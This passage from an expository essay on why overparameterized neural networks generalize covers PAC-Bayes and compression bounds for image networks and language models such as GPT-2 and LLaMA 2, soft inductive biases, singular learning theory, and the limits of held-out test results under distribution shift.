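Zhang and colleagues also tested whether techniques for preventing overfitting explain why the networks predict well. Randomly cropping the photographs and penalizing large weights raised the accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.8% to 89.1%, so most of the accuracy must have another source. In another test they randomized only some of the labels. The network still fitted all of them, and its error on new examples rose steadily with the share of random labels. It had evidently learned the pattern in the unchanged labels while memorizing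 the random ones.

Some researchers suggested that gradient descent itself favors simple hypotheses. For predictors that are weighted sums of features, it tends to find the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. But small weights are a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting such a predictor, the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the error on new digits fell by half.

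### Bounds for the hypothesis that training finds

PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter because they depend on the particular hypotheses a learner ends up with. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first useful ones for networks with many more weights than training examples in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection.

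Their prior π was a normal distribution centred on the network's random initial weights. After training, they replaced the network with a distribution ρ centred near the trained weights, and adjusted its centre and spread to minimise the bound. A wide spread can lower the divergence D(ρ, π), but it also raises the training error if the exact weights matter. For a network with 471,000 weights, the exact values turned out not to matter much. The divergence was 5,144, which is small compared with 55,000 examples, and the average training error was still only 2.8%. When they trained a network of the same design on random labels, the divergence was about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous. So this bound, unlike those for the whole class, distinguishes the two cases.

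Other researchers use the Occam's razor bound described earlier, and give more weight to networks that they can store in a small file. If a compressed network takes up C bits, its weight is roughly 2^(−C), and the bound adds about

√( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

to the training error. Storing the 1.6 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network at the usual 32 bits each would add about 1,900 percentage points. To add only 10 points, the file would have to be about 180 bytes long, which is enough for about 180 characters of plain text. Researchers get much closer to this than one might expect by letting training vary the weights only along a small number of random directions. A short program can regenerate the starting weights and the directions, so the file needs to record only how far to move along each. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a 2022 bound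 based on compression that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its loss is the average log loss per token, in bits. This loss has no upper limit, so they mixed each forecast with a small share of random guessing. They treated whole documents as the examples because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

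The table compares these bounds with measurements on separate data, along with a recent result from *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026). Guessing every token at random would give a loss of 15.62 bits.

| Source and network | Data | Upper limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 471,000 weights | Digits in two groups | 16.1% | 3.4% |
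| Dziugaite and Roy, 2.4 million weights | Digits in two groups | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, compressed GPT-2 | Web text | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ordinary GPT-2 | Web text | 70.76 bits | 4.35 bits |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization*, 4.2 million weights | Images | 8.8% | 0.8% |

Of the two GPT-2 networks in the table, the ordinary one predicts far better but has a vacuous bound, while the compressed one has a useful bound but often writes ungrammatical text. The figures for the digits apply to networks whose weights are redrawn from ρ for each prediction, not to the trained network itself.

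*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) solves much of this problem by counting tokens instead of documents. Its proof allows each token to depend on those before it. The 1.2 trillion tokens were enough to give meaningful limits for Meta's LLaMA 2 networks stored at about two bits per weight, without changing how Meta had trained them. The version with 7 billion weights has a loss of at most 4.28 bits, and its top-ranked next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the version with 70 billion weights, the limits are 6.39 bits and 58.3%, although it fits the text better. By the formula above, storing the smaller version adds about 6 percentage points to the limit on the error rate, and storing the larger one adds about 20.

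These limits concern what would happen if someone drew a new next token for each context already in the sample. They do not cover new contexts. In defence of the measure, the paper reports that an estimate of it closely tracks how well GPT-2 networks of different sizes perform on other tasks.

A larger network need not have a worse bound if its training data grow too. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of weights per training token constant. As networks grow under this condition, their losses vary less from token to token and compression degrades them less, so the bound allows a smaller generalization gap.

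*Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bounds a network's error without measuring its weights. The bound is the sum of the error of a simple classifier that uses the network's internal representation of each input, the rate at which this classifier disagrees with the network, and a measure of how stable the training is. For a standard image network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, the bound is within 8 percentage points of the network's test error.

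### A flexible class with a soft preference

Wilson thinks that benign overfitting was never mysterious, and that it was a mistake to suppose a learner must exclude hypotheses to avoid overfitting. The learner can instead keep a very flexible class of hypotheses and prefer some to others that fit the data equally well. He calls this preference a "soft inductive bias", and a Bayesian prior provides one.

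His main example is a polynomial with many terms, such as one of degree 150. The learner minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty

Σ γ^j × w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x^10 costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of 1. When the errors are squared differences, minimizing this sum amounts to finding the most probable polynomial under a normal prior that allows less and less variation in the higher coefficients. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner chooses a straight line. If the data are pure noise, it can use the higher terms to fit the noise. This simple learner therefore behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiment. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a version of degree 15 did at least as well at every sample size as both a quadratic and a polynomial of degree 15 without the penalty.

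Wilson also repeated the experiment with partly random labels, using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method with a prior directly over functions. The Gaussian process fitted every label and still predicted new photographs reasonably well. P(D), the probability that the prior gave to the observed labels, fell as more of them became random. P(D) is the denominator of Bayes's rule, and it is high when the prior gives much of its weight to functions that fit the labels, so a Bayesian can tell from the training data alone that one set of labels suits the prior better than another.

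For networks, Wilson argues that the preference comes mostly from the architecture and not from gradient descent. He cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly drew all the weights at random until a network fit the training examples. These networks predicted new cases about as well as trained ones. When labels contain no noise, drawing hypotheses from a prior until one fits is a way to sample from the posterior, so these experiments suggest that a prior over weights already favours functions that predict well. This method would take far too long for a large network.

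### How a posterior weighs regions of weights

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, helps explain how a prior that spreads belief evenly over the weights can still favour some functions. A Bayesian model is singular if, for example, many settings of the weights produce the same distribution. Neural networks are singular. If a network multiplies a unit's output by zero, for instance, the weights leading into that unit can change without affecting the network's output.

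*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses an example with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the divergence from the truth is a²b², so any setting with either weight at zero is perfect. About 5.6% of all settings have a divergence below 0.0001. If the divergence were a² + b² instead, only one setting would be perfect, and about 0.008% of settings would come that close. Ten thousand examples are barely enough to detect a divergence of 0.0001. With an even prior, the settings that the data don't rule out therefore have about 700 times as much prior probability in the first (singular) case as in the second.

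In general, the share of prior weight with a divergence below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model with d parameters it is d/2, which is 1 in the second case above. In the singular case it is only 1/2. Watanabe proved that with n examples,

−ln P(D) ≈ n × L + λ ln n,

where L is the average log loss of the best weights on the data. The same formula applies to separate regions of weights, and the region with the lowest total gets the most posterior probability.

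Suppose one region has a learning coefficient of 5 and another has a coefficient of 20, but the second fits better by 0.01 per example. With n examples, the second region gains 0.01n in fit and loses 15 ln n to complexity. If we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior favours the first region until there are about 14,000 examples, and then favours the second. Structural risk minimization switched from thresholds to intervals in a similar way, but the learner had to list the classes and their penalties, whereas here the penalty follows from Bayes's rule and the shape of the model.

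*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists demanding conditions for the theory: i.i.d. data, a bounded set of parameters, and probabilities that vary very smoothly with those parameters. The formula also describes what happens as data grow without limit for a fixed network, whereas many real networks have more weights than examples.

Gradient descent does not compute a posterior. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have confirmed singular learning theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages seen in ordinary training is still a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* likewise treats it as a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. So for now, the theory explains an ideal Bayesian with a neural network better than it explains networks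 trained by gradient descent.

### Why the preference suits the data

Even a complete account of which hypotheses networks tend to learn would leave open the question of why those hypotheses predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that recent explanations do not fully answer it. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a hypothesis class to a small gap between training error and risk. The newer explanations apply the word "simplicity" to properties of single hypotheses, such as small weights or a short description, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think they use the word in place of such a theorem.

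Wilson could reply that he has a theorem, since the compression bound applies to single hypotheses. This is a fair reply about certification, because a network that fits 50,000 examples and compresses to a very small file probably has low risk, whatever the source of the data. But, as with small classes, the theorem does not require the favoured functions to be simple. Simplicity matters in practice because short files can fit the labels of real photographs but not random labels, a difference that the bound reflects but does not explain.

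Wilson's explanation is that both naturally occurring data and neural networks tend to have short descriptions. He cites evidence for both claims, and they may well be right. But saying that a prior works because the world resembles it restates what we wanted to explain. A fuller explanation would require facts about how photographs and texts are produced, just as the engineer who used thresholds needed facts about switches. It would also have to show that networks are biased toward the patterns those processes produce.

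The PAC-Bayes results show that learning theory can tell us something useful about large networks, and the Bayesian account makes it much less surprising that a learner can fit noise and still predict well. But neither would have let us predict, before training, that a network would succeed on photographs.

### What test results support

Practitioners seldom rely on these bounds, because they can test a network on examples kept out of training. With 10,000 test images, the risk is, with 95% probability, at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, however many weights the network has. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) confirms that the best bounds computed from training data are still much weaker than estimates from held-out examples.

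However, a test result is evidence only about data like the test data. A network that misreads 2% of test digits may misread a larger share of digits from a different scanner, and a larger test set from the original scanner would not reveal the problem. The bounds for GPT-2 have the same limitation, since they apply to documents from the same source as the training text, while people use language models for many other things.

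Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) warn in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that most ways of measuring a network's uncertainty are calibrated only for i.i.d. data, so whether the stated uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, as a Bayesian might hope, depends on the method. A hospital that buys a new scanner therefore needs newly labelled images from it, even if the network's stated confidence has not changed.
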